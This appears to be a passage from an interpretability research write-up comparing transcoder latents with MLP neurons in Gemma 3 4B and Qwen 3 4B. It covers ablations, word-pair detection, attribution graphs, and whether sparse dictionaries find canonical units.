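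Of the 87 latents, 63 had output directions that closely matched one of the 28 neurons, and their activations across pairs of numbers also looked similar. The other 24 matched less well. Removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, while removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training.

That reading doesn't quite fit the results. If the 24 latents did nothing, removing all 87 should have lowered accuracy to about 75%, not 31%. The 24 seem to do enough of the calculation to support the model when the other 63 are removed. Even so, the transcoder mostly rediscovered neurons in this example, and split the work of 28 neurons among three times as many latents.

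### What transcoders add to the neurons

Neurons have the advantage of being part of the model, so they don't change with a dictionary's seed or width. Together they also reproduce the MLP exactly. But many are polysemantic, so they are not atomic. When a language model was given the texts that most activated each neuron, it could tell neurons apart about as well as it could transcoder latents. It did noticeably worse on neurons when the texts came from the whole range of activations.

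Transcoders also reconstruct the MLP's output better than its most active neurons do. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the most active neurons on each token gives a larger error than always guessing the mean. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that applying a single trained linear map to the output of those neurons brought the model's predictions closer to the original model's than transcoders did, although reconstruction remained worse. This comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the linear map was trained partly on the model's predictions and most transcoders are not.

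Transcoders improve on neurons most clearly in detecting word pairs such as "social security". For each of 1,500 common pairs, the researchers chose the neuron or latent in the first six layers that detected it best, then checked whether the text that activated it most contained the pair. The pair appeared in 75.6% of these texts for Gemma Scope 2's latents in Gemma 3 4B, and in almost none for neurons. The advantage depends on how the transcoder is trained. On Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a Matryoshka transcoder and 2.6% for a plain TopK one.

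These latents may not describe the model, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure themselves. A sparse dictionary benefits from an entry for a common word pair whether or not the model treats the pair as a unit. But groups of eight neurons could detect the pairs very accurately, so the information is in the MLP, and the transcoder puts it in a single latent where a researcher can find it.

Another example shows that a latent can be clearer than any neuron without being arbitrary. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons were active at layer 22. One responded to "red" and "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to "red", "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had latents that responded only to "red". A mixture of four neurons reproduced the output direction of one of these latents with a similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the best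 single neuron. For the same prompt, Gemma Scope 2's graph contained only neuron features, one of which responded to both "red" and "transparent".

Results from attribution graphs also favour Gemma Scope 2. At the usual L0 of 10 to 100, its transcoders for Gemma 3 4B had higher replacement scores than the most active neurons. The TopK transcoders in the study had no such advantage.

This evidence covers only MLPs. A small check on two SAEs for MLP outputs found the same pattern, and neuron features made up about three quarters of the recurring latents. Residual-stream SAEs, which most people use to look for concepts, remain untested. The residual stream has no neurons of its own, so there is no ready-made list of units to compare the latents with.

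### Useful without being unique

The usual reply to these results is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* recommends trying several widths and keeping whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly describe an SAE as a practical way of dividing up activation space, not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

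The reply is right for many purposes. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the "unknown name" direction from Gemma's weights, the model refused much less often. That result would still hold if a dictionary trained with another seed had split the direction in two, because the evidence comes from changing the model. The dictionary only helped them choose what to change. Even a latent that recurs in just one run in twenty can lead to a good experiment.

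The reply does not justify claims about the list of latents itself. If two equally good dictionaries share 30% of their latents, then how many latents concern deception, and whether any do, depends partly on the random seed. So does whether a model appears to have three apostrophe features or one. Such claims need support from several runs and widths, or a description that doesn't depend on the choice of latents, such as the shared set of directions that unstable latents occupy.

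Anyone with the weights can also check a transcoder latent without further training, by comparing its two directions with those of every neuron in the layer. A close match means that the latent tracks something the model certainly contains, and that the neuron itself is worth examining. If no neuron matches, the next step is to look for the latent in a second training run.
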